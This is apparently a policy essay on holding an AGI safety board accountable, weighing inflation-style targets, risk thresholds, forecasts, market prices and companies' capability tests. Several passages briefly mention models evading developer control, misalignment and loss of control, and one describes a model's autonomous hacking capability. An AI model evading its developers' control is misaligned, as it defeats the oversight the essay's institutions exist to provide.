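If a board's mandate is to make AGI "safe and beneficial", it could excuse disappointing safety results by claiming to have been working on benefits, or excuse a lack of benefits by claiming to have been working on safety. Tirole (2022), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, makes the same point about proposals that central banks should also fight climate change. He argues that a body with one narrow mission can't excuse a failure by pointing to a different goal. According to Dewatripont and colleagues, agencies with several missions receive less autonomy as a result. This suggests that an AGI board with a broad mandate would be less likely to get a central bank's independence.

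### Work and results that outsiders can see

Wilson's book also contains a well-known way of sorting public bodies into four kinds, based on whether managers can observe staff's daily work and whether they can observe its results.

| | Results visible | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Work visible** | Production, e.g. a tax office | Procedural, e.g. an army in peacetime |
| **Work hidden** | Craft, e.g. an army at war | Coping, e.g. a diplomatic service |

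A tax office can count the returns its staff process and the money they collect. In a peacetime army, officers can watch every drill but can't find out whether the drills would win a war, so they judge soldiers by whether they follow procedure. Once a war starts, generals can't see what each unit is doing but soon learn who is winning. A diplomat's managers can't watch most of the diplomat's conversations or tell whether they kept the peace. Wilson called organisations like this, where managers can observe neither the work nor its results, coping organisations. He thought they were the hardest to manage, and noticed that their managers tend to concentrate on whatever they can count, which in a police force might be traffic tickets.

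The Monetary Policy Committee is close to a production organisation, since it publishes its votes and the statistics office publishes inflation every month, although much of the inflation result is due to luck. An AGI board that voted on safety cases would look more like a peacetime army, because legislators could check that the engineers had submitted a case and that the board had read it and voted on it, but not whether the safeguards would hold against a model more capable than any before. The search for unknown hazards would be closer to diplomacy, because to an outsider a month of careful searching that finds nothing looks much like a month of idleness.

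An agency can move between Wilson's categories, as the army's case shows. A serious accident would make an AGI board's results visible, but legislators want to judge the board before that happens. They have a better chance of making its work visible, for example by requiring it to keep records that an inspector can read. That would help with the search too, though the inspector would need enough expertise to judge whether the search was good as well as whether it was well documented.

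### Officials or politicians?

If outsiders can't measure how well a board does its job, one option is to give the job to politicians, whom voters can at least remove. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2004) finds, however, that technical tasks tend to suit officials better. In its model, the outcome of a policy is the policymaker's ability plus his effort, and the public sees only the total. An official wants to look able, so every extra unit of effort helps his reputation. A politician wants to be re-elected, and for that he only has to do better than voters expect an average replacement to do. When ability varies a lot, as it does in technical work, a little extra effort rarely decides whether a politician is re-elected, so he makes less effort.

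Alesina and Tabellini also argue that officials do better where politicians would be tempted to break a promise, or where small, powerful groups have a lot at stake. They argue that politicians do better where the public's preferences are unstable, which makes flexibility valuable, and where a policy creates losers whom the government should compensate. They mainly contrast monetary policy, where most people agree on the goal, with foreign policy, where American preferences changed sharply after 11 September 2001.

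Some features of an AGI project favour leaving decisions to officials. The work is highly technical, promises to pause are hard to keep, and a few companies have enormous sums at stake. Other features count against this. Nobody knows what the public will want once the systems exist, and an event like those of 2001 could suddenly change people's minds. Many people could also lose out, such as those whose jobs AGI takes over.

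The model assumes that the public sees the outcome, which is a more serious limitation here than in monetary policy. Adding luck to the outcome weakens the incentives of both officials and politicians, but not equally. With the figures from the earlier inflation illustration, a standard deviation of 1 for ability and 2 for luck, observers credit an official with only a fifth of any good result, so his reward for extra effort falls to a fifth of what it was. A politician's reward falls only to about 45%, because he cares about the chance of passing a threshold, which depends on the standard deviation of outcomes, and luck raises that from 1 to about 2.2. If luck dominates completely, neither has any reason to try. The argument that concern for reputation makes officials work harder is therefore much weaker for preventing rare disasters than for setting interest rates, but the argument that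 politicians break promises still applies.

Alesina and Tabellini also ask which tasks politicians would choose to delegate, and get a different answer. Politicians keep tasks that bring in campaign contributions or let them favour groups of voters, and delegate risky ones so that someone else takes the blame. This suggests that they would willingly delegate the safety mandate but be reluctant to give up the benefit mandate, and that a government may set up an insulated safety board only to have someone else to blame.

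### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has written the most detailed account of when a democracy may give power to people whom politicians can't control. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, rejects the usual justification, that the subject is too technical for politicians, since experts could advise in public and leave the decision to a minister. Insulation needs a stronger reason. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his list of conditions, which he would apply only after wide public debate:

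- Legislators can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
- Governments have trouble committing credibly to a settled policy.
- People can confidently expect the policy instruments to work, and there are relevant experts outside the agency.
- The agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or materially shift political power.
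- The legislature can oversee both the agency's performance and the regime itself through its committees.
- Society can give the agency's members enough esteem to hold them to the goal.

An AGI board meets the commitment condition most easily, because a project under pressure from a rival will find it hard to keep a promise to pause. A catastrophe would also be a major social cost by any standard. Preferences are less settled. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a disaster, but people disagree about how much risk to accept for faster medical progress or a lead over another country, and an AGI board would make that choice every time it approved a training run.

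The goal is the hardest condition to meet. Tucker says outsiders must be able to monitor the objective, and a legislature with several objectives should rank them. "Prevent severe harm" resembles the American law that tells the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", which he cites as an example of vagueness. However, that agency answers to the President from day to day, so voters have some control over how it interprets those words. Tucker also says a precise objective stops politicians from changing policy through appointments. He contrasts this with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must protect investors, keep markets orderly and help companies raise capital, with no ranking. In 2018 its new chair was planning to put more weight on raising capital. A President who wanted faster AI development could shift an AGI board's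 policy in the same way, by appointing members who thought the existing margin of safety was already adequate.

The board's instruments are also unproven. Refusing permission for a training run would stop that run, but not one in another country. Less drastic measures, such as safeguards against misuse, depend on techniques that engineers are still developing. Central banks have the same problem with their newer tools for preventing financial crises. Money and Banking says regulators are far from able to predict the effects of those tools reliably. There are plenty of AI experts outside government, but many work for the companies the board would oversee or compete with.

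A board that decides who may use the most capable systems would affect the distribution of wealth and power, even if the law limited it to technical safety. A carefully drafted remit could do more to meet this condition than to meet any of the others, by leaving decisions about use to ministers.

Tucker points out that legislators can't judge bank supervisors' work until a bank fails, because supervisors say they can't publish what they know about individual banks. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values. An AGI board would be difficult to oversee for the same reason, since its secrets would be at least as sensitive and would include detailed descriptions of how to misuse a model. Closed hearings might help if the legislative committee had its own technical staff.

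Esteem might be the board's best hope after commitment. Judges and central bankers value their peers' good opinion, and members of a board with power over such an important technology would have a lot of status to lose.

Tucker would therefore probably oppose fully insulating a board from politics if its only goal couldn't be monitored. He thinks it sensible to leave a function under political control if it can't meet his principles. But these are strict, and he admits that legislators almost always ignore the requirement of a clear goal, according to a review of his book in The American Interest. The review says he means the principles as a guide to good practice rather than a veto. Money and Banking finds that the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability falls short of them, but still considers the commitment problem serious enough to justify its independence. Supporters of an AGI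 board could make the same argument, and the harm they want to prevent is worse than a banking crisis. But they would need to explain why a minister advised in public by the same experts couldn't do the job.

Tucker also proposes that an agency with more than one mission have a separate committee for each, with most members sitting on only one. He cites Wilson, and Holmstrom and Milgrom, to argue that a single committee would be inclined to put the most prominent mission first. Under this rule, an AGI project with both a safety mandate and a benefit mandate would need two boards with a few members in common.

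### The case for weak incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder works best when paid a flat fee, and Tirole's 1993 paper extends that reasoning to government. He argues that many public goals can't be measured, so strong rewards for the measurable ones would damage the rest, and formal incentives should be weak. On this view, the members of an AGI board would be better off without a number like an inflation target. A legislature that insisted on one anyway might get excellent test scores and no search, as in the worked example.

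Officials with weak formal incentives still have people watching them. Tirole cites Wilson's observation that the director of the FBI met congressional committees more than eighteen times a year, and a 1988 estimate that the manager of an American weapons programme spent 30–50% of his time defending it within the Department of Defense and Congress. This scrutiny didn't depend on a target, but it took time the managers could have spent on their work.

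Professional reputation can also reward work that the public never sees. Tirole notes that Federal Trade Commission staff tend to emphasise the legal side of a case when lawyers handle it and the economic side when economists do, perhaps because each group wants to impress its own profession. A safety board might benefit from the same motive. Security engineers admire colleagues who find flaws that everyone else has missed, so a board with many of them would have a reason to search for unknown hazards even if no legislator could tell a good search from a bad one. If its members came mostly from laboratories where people earn admiration by building more capable models, the same motive would discourage that search.

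The inference is sound as advice about pay and dismissal, but it is less convincing as an answer to legislators who want to know whether to trust the board. A profession's opinion is useful to them only if the profession is independent of the project and willing to criticise it in public. Tirole worries that officials who know more than their political masters can use that advantage to favour an interest group. His remedy is to rely less on officials' judgement and more on fixed rules, which gives them fewer chances to do such favours. A rule such as "no training run above this size without a vote" would be easy to check and hard to corrupt. But nobody can write a rule for a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the work worth 3 in the example most needs the discretion that Tirole would reduce.

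## Could the probability of catastrophe be the target?

Legislators who judge a board by its test results may get a board that neglects the dangers the tests leave out. They could avoid this by targeting the probability that the project's systems will cause a catastrophe. A minister could require in the remit that this probability stay below, say, 1 in 10,000 a year. Unforeseen hazards would count towards the figure as much as familiar ones. The probability of catastrophe would therefore be a final target, like inflation, and no other number comes as close to what the safety mandate is for.

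A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm people will accept. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have used such limits for decades.

### Where the nuclear and aviation numbers came from

American nuclear law is as vague as "keep it safe". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that meant. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, describes how the regulator came to use numbers. For two decades engineers judged reactors against pessimistic assumptions, because nobody could estimate how likely an accident was. A 1975 study provided the first method for doing so, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 gave the regulator a reason to adopt numbers.

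In 1983 the NRC adopted a set of safety goals for a two-year trial. One was that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be less than 1 in 10,000 for each year a reactor runs. The final policy of 1986 left that figure out and kept two goals about health. The risk that someone living near a plant would die promptly in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and a similar limit applied to cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit on prompt deaths came to roughly 5 in 10 million a year.

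The commissioners revived the core-damage figure in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", but refused to make it a licensing standard because the estimates were too uncertain. An operator gets a licence by complying with detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. The NRC (1997) acknowledged that even when its staff used the goals this way, they did not state how confident they were that a goal had been met.

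The NRC also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it had no basis for measuring them. The commissioners agreed that how well people run a plant is vital to safety, but they treated it as a source of uncertainty because they couldn't quantify it in the same way. An AGI board could not make the same exclusions, because misuse, the counterpart of sabotage, is one of the main harms it would exist to prevent, and much of its work would be checking how well the project is run.

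Aviation's figure is one in a billion per flight hour for each system failure that would prevent a safe landing. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this figure to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators started from a severe accident rate of about one per million flight hours. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that there were at most a hundred ways for the systems to cause a catastrophe and divided the rate equally among them, which gave one in a billion.

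The FAA warns that the resulting value is not an accident-rate goal and that meeting it is not enough. A design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. Manufacturers also can't use a calculation to dismiss a failure that experience indicates can happen. The value is a working rule for engineers that began with an accident rate regulators could observe, and nobody has such a rate for AGI.

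### From component failures to one number

Engineers build these probabilities from the failure rates of parts. An event tree starts with a mishap and follows what could happen next. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities when several things must all fail, and add them when any one failure would be enough.

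Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 3% of the time. If both fail, the operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The annual chance of core damage by this route is 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 4.5 in a million. Engineers do the same for every route they can think of and add up the results.

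The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. If one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the chance of losing both rises from 0.09% to about 0.23%, and this route to core damage becomes more than two and a half times as likely. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve at once would be about 1 in 100 billion.

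The FAA asks manufacturers to separately study shared causes such as fires, leaking fluids and bird strikes. A study can still miss one, or rest on a wrong assumption about how people will react. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly if a new flight-control feature on its 737 MAX misfired. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to require manufacturers to document such assumptions, and the 2024 guidance includes that instruction.

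### What the nuclear record shows

Raju, a physicist, compared the nuclear industry's calculated accident rates with its history. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and he counted eight reactors with core-damage accidents, three of them at Fukushima. That is about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The manufacturers of three newer designs had claimed rates between 1 in 10 million and 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. He calculated that the record ruled out the lowest of these claims with near certainty, even if reactors had become much safer over time.

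The record also looks poor against the NRC's more modest 1 in 10,000. If that had been the true rate everywhere, we would expect one or two accidents. There were six, counting Fukushima as one, and the chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 200.

Defenders of the industry reasonably reply that not all the world's reactors were built or run to American standards. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* points out that most core-damage events happened in the industry's early years, many at experimental reactors (which Raju excluded). It reports American core-damage estimates of 2 to 5 in 100,000 in the early 2000s. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, from Scientists for Global Responsibility, summarises a study finding that costly accidents became much less frequent after Chernobyl in 1986 and that their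 rate has stayed roughly the same since.

US commercial reactors have had one core-melt accident, Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. That is consistent with the 1 in 10,000 goal and also with a rate ten times worse, so after more than half a century of commercial nuclear power, nobody can tell from the outcomes whether the US industry is meeting its best-known target.

### What a clean record proves

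An AGI board would be in an even weaker position. Suppose each project has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of getting through *n* project-years without one is about e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is 3. After *n* project-years without a catastrophe, outsiders can therefore be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

Ten projects running for three years make 30 project-years, so a record with no catastrophes would rule out only risks above about 10% a year per project. Confirming a target of 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 catastrophe-free project-years, or 3,000 years for ten projects.

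A clean record is also weak evidence about which of two boards is better. An MP might think it equally likely that the projects are running a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in 100. After 30 project-years without a catastrophe, she should think the safer figure 57% likely, so she would have learned less about the projects than she could learn about a central bank from a few months of inflation figures.

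The calculation also makes a safe record look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes that every year is alike. AI projects build more capable systems each year, so three safe years with weaker models are little evidence that the fourth will be safe. And if the catastrophe were bad enough to kill everyone, any record a legislature could review would be clean, however high the risk had been.

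Even if a board cut the risk of catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, there would very probably be no catastrophe before or after the cut, so legislators would have to rely on somebody's estimate of the risk.

### The Shuttle's two sets of odds

NASA had estimates of this kind for the Space Shuttle. The *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported to the presidential commission that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

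The estimates for the main engines alone were just as far apart. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman could see who was closer without a sophisticated model. The official responsible for range safety had looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought that great care might get the failure rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

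The Shuttle program eventually flew 135 missions and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and then *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if management's figure had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' 1 in 100 had been right.

On the morning of the *Challenger* launch, though, the record was 24 flights and no losses. By the 3/*n* rule, it ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8, so it didn't contradict either group's estimate. Managers took the earlier flights as evidence of safety. They knew that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on some of those flights. On one flight, the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

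Feynman also found that the standards had slipped. Engine certification began with a rule that two sample engines must run without failure for twice the time allowed in service. Officials later applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines, and then proposed to count a cracked turbine blade as a success as long as it hadn't broken. Feynman suspected that management's optimism came partly from a wish to reassure the government and keep its funding. The managers of an AGI project that had to show its funders a low probability would have the same motive. Their engineers might well have a more honest figure, but the board would see management's.

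### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recognize these difficulties but still argue for risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. When they wrote, some AI companies had published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, but none seemed to have said what probability of disaster it would accept. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, and would do better to choose the level in advance. A company that waits for the risk estimate can always decide that the result is acceptable. A limit in deaths or dollars would also let a company compare the risks from hacking and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm.

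They don't want the threshold to decide anything by itself, though. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They consider the current estimates "highly unreliable" because there have been few incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might attack and what is vulnerable.

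A binding threshold would give a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures or require outside assessors. They also suggest having different people estimate the added risk at each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the total. But somebody has to combine the estimates, and that brings back the problem with the generators. An attacker whom AI has helped through the first stage may be more likely than average to get through the next, and an assessor who sees only one stage could miss that.

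The remit would also have to specify whether the target covers total risk or only the risk that the project adds. Terrorists and hackers would pose some risk without AI, so Koessler and colleagues think a threshold should usually limit the increase that a model causes. But if a rival has already released a similar model, the increase from another one may be close to zero. A board could then meet its target by waiting for a competitor to release a model first, and every company could use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

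An AGI project would also have to choose the level of its target. Central banks have mostly settled on an inflation target of around 2%, but safety regulators accept very different amounts of risk. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country. Maritime regulators instead calculated how much economic benefit aviation produces per death and applied that ratio to shipping. They measured the benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of what people hope for from AGI, such as scientific discoveries.

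### Building the estimate

Researchers have started to build the models that a threshold would need. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for building them. The modeller divides the risk into scenarios and estimates three things for each: how often someone starts the sequence of events, how likely it is to reach its end, and how much harm would follow. The argument for using numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong, whereas a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase attacks is much harder to refute, so people learn little from it.

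*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to hacking. The modellers start with the risk from attackers who don't use AI and adjust each factor according to how well AI models score on two tests of hacking skill. They combine the factors in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, and sample from it to get a range of possible harm instead of one figure. Some of the estimates come from language models instead of human experts, and the study compares the two.

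Such ranges can easily be too wide for a target. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is the product of three factors, and experts' 90% range for each extends a factor of ten either way. If their errors are independent, the range for the product extends a factor of about 54 either way. A central estimate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a range from about 1 in 540,000 to 1 in 185. A fourth factor of the same kind would widen this to a factor of 100 either way. The board could report that it had met its target, a critic could say that it had missed by a factor of 50, and both estimates would be within the range.

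The risk of hacking is also easier to estimate than the risk of losing control of an advanced AI system, because criminals attack computer systems every day and some victims report it, while nobody has a baseline for loss of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for the most capable AI as "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries. Past data on rare and severe harms are sparse or absent, so modellers may have to rely on expert judgement, and few people have studied how reliable that judgement is in this field.

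The companies have not gone far towards estimating this probability either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework 9% for its method of modelling risk. The framework reserves its strictest treatment for "High" and "Critical" capabilities, which implicitly depend on the probability and severity of harm, but it gives little detail on how OpenAI determined them.

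### Laws that define the harm without the odds

Legislators have been more willing to put numbers on severity. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law also limits the term to listed types of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages.

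Neither text gives a tolerated probability. "Foreseeable and material" could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000. The European Union's AI Act requires measures that take account of how severe and probable the risks are, but it gives no figure either. The accompanying code of practice lets companies write their own criteria for what is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by what a model can do instead of by the odds of harm.

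Congress also left the number to the regulator in nuclear power. An AGI board could choose its own tolerated probability of catastrophe, much as the Federal Reserve chose its 2% inflation target. But the Fed can't choose how statisticians measure inflation, whereas the board might also commission the risk estimates it compares with its target. Koessler and colleagues consider public regulators the most legitimate body to set the level.

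The statutory definitions would also make an odd target, because an incident that killed 51 people would count as one catastrophe, the same as one that killed a billion. The NRC's advisers dealt with this in 1980 by proposing limits that gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths. An AGI remit would probably need several probabilities, each for a different scale of harm, and the most important ones would be the hardest to estimate.

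### Asking forecasters

If a project can't be trusted to estimate its own risk, outsiders could do it. The most careful attempt so far is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events, spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

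Spread evenly over the 78 years, these estimates come to about 1 in 20,000 a year for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,600 a year for the specialists. If the target for the whole industry had been 1 in 10,000 a year, the superforecasters would have put the risk at about half the limit, and the specialists at about four times the limit.

More discussion doesn't seem to narrow the disagreement. In a later project, the institute paired eleven people who were worried about AI with eleven who were sceptical, and had them spend weeks on each other's arguments. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% at the end and the sceptics' was 0.12%, both close to where they had started.

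Larger surveys show a similar spread, and their results depend heavily on wording. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% in one version of the question and 10% in another that mentioned humans failing to control the systems. The public's answers vary even more with how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute found that their median answer was a few per cent when it asked for a percentage, and far below one in a million when it first showed them examples of very unlikely events.

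These figures are old for this field, but newer ones would have the same weakness. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody can check whether their skill carries over to questions that resolve in 2100. The tournament's organisers could not reward accuracy on extinction, so they rewarded forecasters partly for predicting what other forecasters would say. The survey questions also cover AI as a whole, so a board that refused to approve a dangerous training run would hardly change the median, even if every respondent heard about it.

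### Putting a price on it

Traders have more reason than survey respondents to be careful, because they lose money when they are wrong. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. This could work for a catastrophe on California's scale, but not for extinction. Nobody would be alive to collect the $1, so the price should be close to zero whatever people believe.

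In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, found a way to bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 2030. Ignoring interest, the bet favours Yudkowsky only if the chance of doom is above 50%. But because such a bet is really a loan, its terms also depend on how much the borrower wants the money now and whether the lender trusts him to repay.

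Interest also distorts the prices of contracts on disasters that people would survive. Suppose the interest rate is 4% and the market pays nothing on deposits. In January, a trader who is certain that there will be no catastrophe that year won't pay more than about 96 cents for the "no" side, which pays $1 in December if he is right, because he could earn 4% elsewhere. The "yes" side can therefore trade at 4 cents even if nobody thinks a catastrophe is possible, so its price can't be used to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

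In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using interest rates to gauge the risk. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand higher rates. In the standard model of saving, a yearly extinction risk of 1% adds one percentage point to the real (after-inflation) interest rate. This measure needs no payout after a catastrophe, and it would probably rise if panic were widespread. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 adds only 0.01 percentage points, and bond yields often move by more than that in a day for unrelated reasons.

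Insurers already put prices on rare disasters, for example through catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds receive a high rate of interest but lose their money if, say, a strong enough hurricane hits Florida. If a bond pays 6 percentage points more than a safe investment, and modellers expect losses of 2% a year, investors are charging three times the expected loss. That multiple changes with investors' appetite for risk. It rose sharply after Hurricane Ian in 2022, although hurricanes had not become much more likely. For AI, nobody has a trusted estimate of the expected loss, so nobody could tell how much of a bond's extra interest reflected the risk and how much was markup.

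Insurers seem wary of pricing AI risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some corporate policies. Even if insurers did price the risk, the premium would reflect only the damages that a company could be made to pay. A firm worth $100 billion has no financial reason to insure against a $10 trillion catastrophe, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid the damages.

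Raju argues that the nuclear industry's stance on liability shows that it doesn't believe its own risk calculations. One manufacturer put the chance of a large release of radioactivity at less than 1 in 10 million a year. If such a release cost $200 billion, the expected loss would be under $20,000 a year, a trivial sum for a power station. Yet reactor suppliers have pressed governments to limit their liability. Part of the reason is that a company may reasonably fear a loss that would destroy it, however improbable. Still, a legislature could learn something by asking an AGI project what liability it would accept without a cap.

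Bond prices give a much better estimate of expected inflation. If an ordinary ten-year government bond yields 4.3% and one whose payments rise with prices yields 2%, investors expect inflation of roughly 2.3%, the gap between the two. The gap also includes a premium for uncertainty, and in late 2008 the American gap fell almost to zero, partly because frightened investors rushed into ordinary bonds, which were easier to sell. But both bonds pay out whatever inflation turns out to be, and economists can estimate the distortion by comparing decades of forecasts with outcomes. They could not do the same for forecasts of catastrophe unless several catastrophes had happened.

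### The estimates against the six tests

A legislature could set an agreed level for the board by vote, though it would have less evidence to base it on than the ministers who chose 2%. Whether the probability of catastrophe passes the other five tests depends on who produces the estimate.

| | Accident record | Project's risk model | Forecaster survey | Market or insurance price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
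| **Publicly observable** | Yes | Only in part, since details could help attackers | Yes | Yes, if a market exists |
| **Frequent** | No, probably all zeros | Yes, at each major decision | Perhaps yearly | Daily |
| **Independently measured** | Yes | No, unless outsiders can rebuild it | Yes | Yes |
| **Responsive** | Not within a human lifetime | Yes, on paper | Barely | Too little to detect |
| **Faithful** | Yes | Only for scenarios in the model | Unknown | Poor for the worst cases |

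The risk model's estimate is the only one of the four that would change when the board did something useful, such as refusing a training run. But it would change because the project's own staff had entered the decision into the model, and they could change it just as easily by entering a decision that made no difference to safety. The Bank of England cannot change the inflation rate this way.

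## Could capability thresholds and safety test scores be the target?

A project that estimates its own chance of causing a catastrophe can change the result by changing how it makes the estimate. A direct test leaves less room for that, because a model either completes the task it is given or doesn't. Most of the safety numbers that AI companies publish come from tests like this. Some measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, and others measure what it tends to do, such as how often it breaks a rule to finish a job.

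All of these numbers would be intermediate targets. For a catastrophe to happen, a model must be able to cause one, then a person must misuse it or the model must misbehave, and then safeguards must fail. Each test covers part of that sequence. A legislature that judged a board by test scores would be relying on the scores to track the danger, much as British governments in the 1980s relied on the money supply to track prices.

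### Three companies' thresholds

A capability threshold turns a test result into a duty to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own development. In each area, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, since it could do damage without being released. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

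Anthropic's version began with numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In May 2025 the company applied the third level's safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not shown this. The safeguards included filters on certain biology questions and tighter security against theft of the model. Since early 2026 Anthropic has relied more on periodic reports in which it argues for an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its judgement partly with the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model working towards aims its developers didn't intend) is "very unlikely".

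Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its September 2025 framework, staff run early-warning tests with an alert set below each level to give them time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the alert for hacking earlier that year, but the company judged that the model had not reached the level.

Each of the three companies defines its own capability thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and chooses the safeguards.

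### How Astra became Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its top level for hacking. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, given strong early results, it "cannot rule out" that level. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

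OpenAI first tested Astra on a public benchmark of known flaws, where it scored 100%. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Finally, experts tested Astra on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

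None of these results can be checked against a number in the definition, which doesn't set how many systems count as "many" or how new an attack has to be. OpenAI's staff reached their conclusion by weighing the evidence as a whole. The Bank of England's Governor has no such discretion and must write an open letter if inflation is 3.1%. The only clear-cut number, 100%, is the least useful for comparing models, because a model twice as good as Astra would get the same score.

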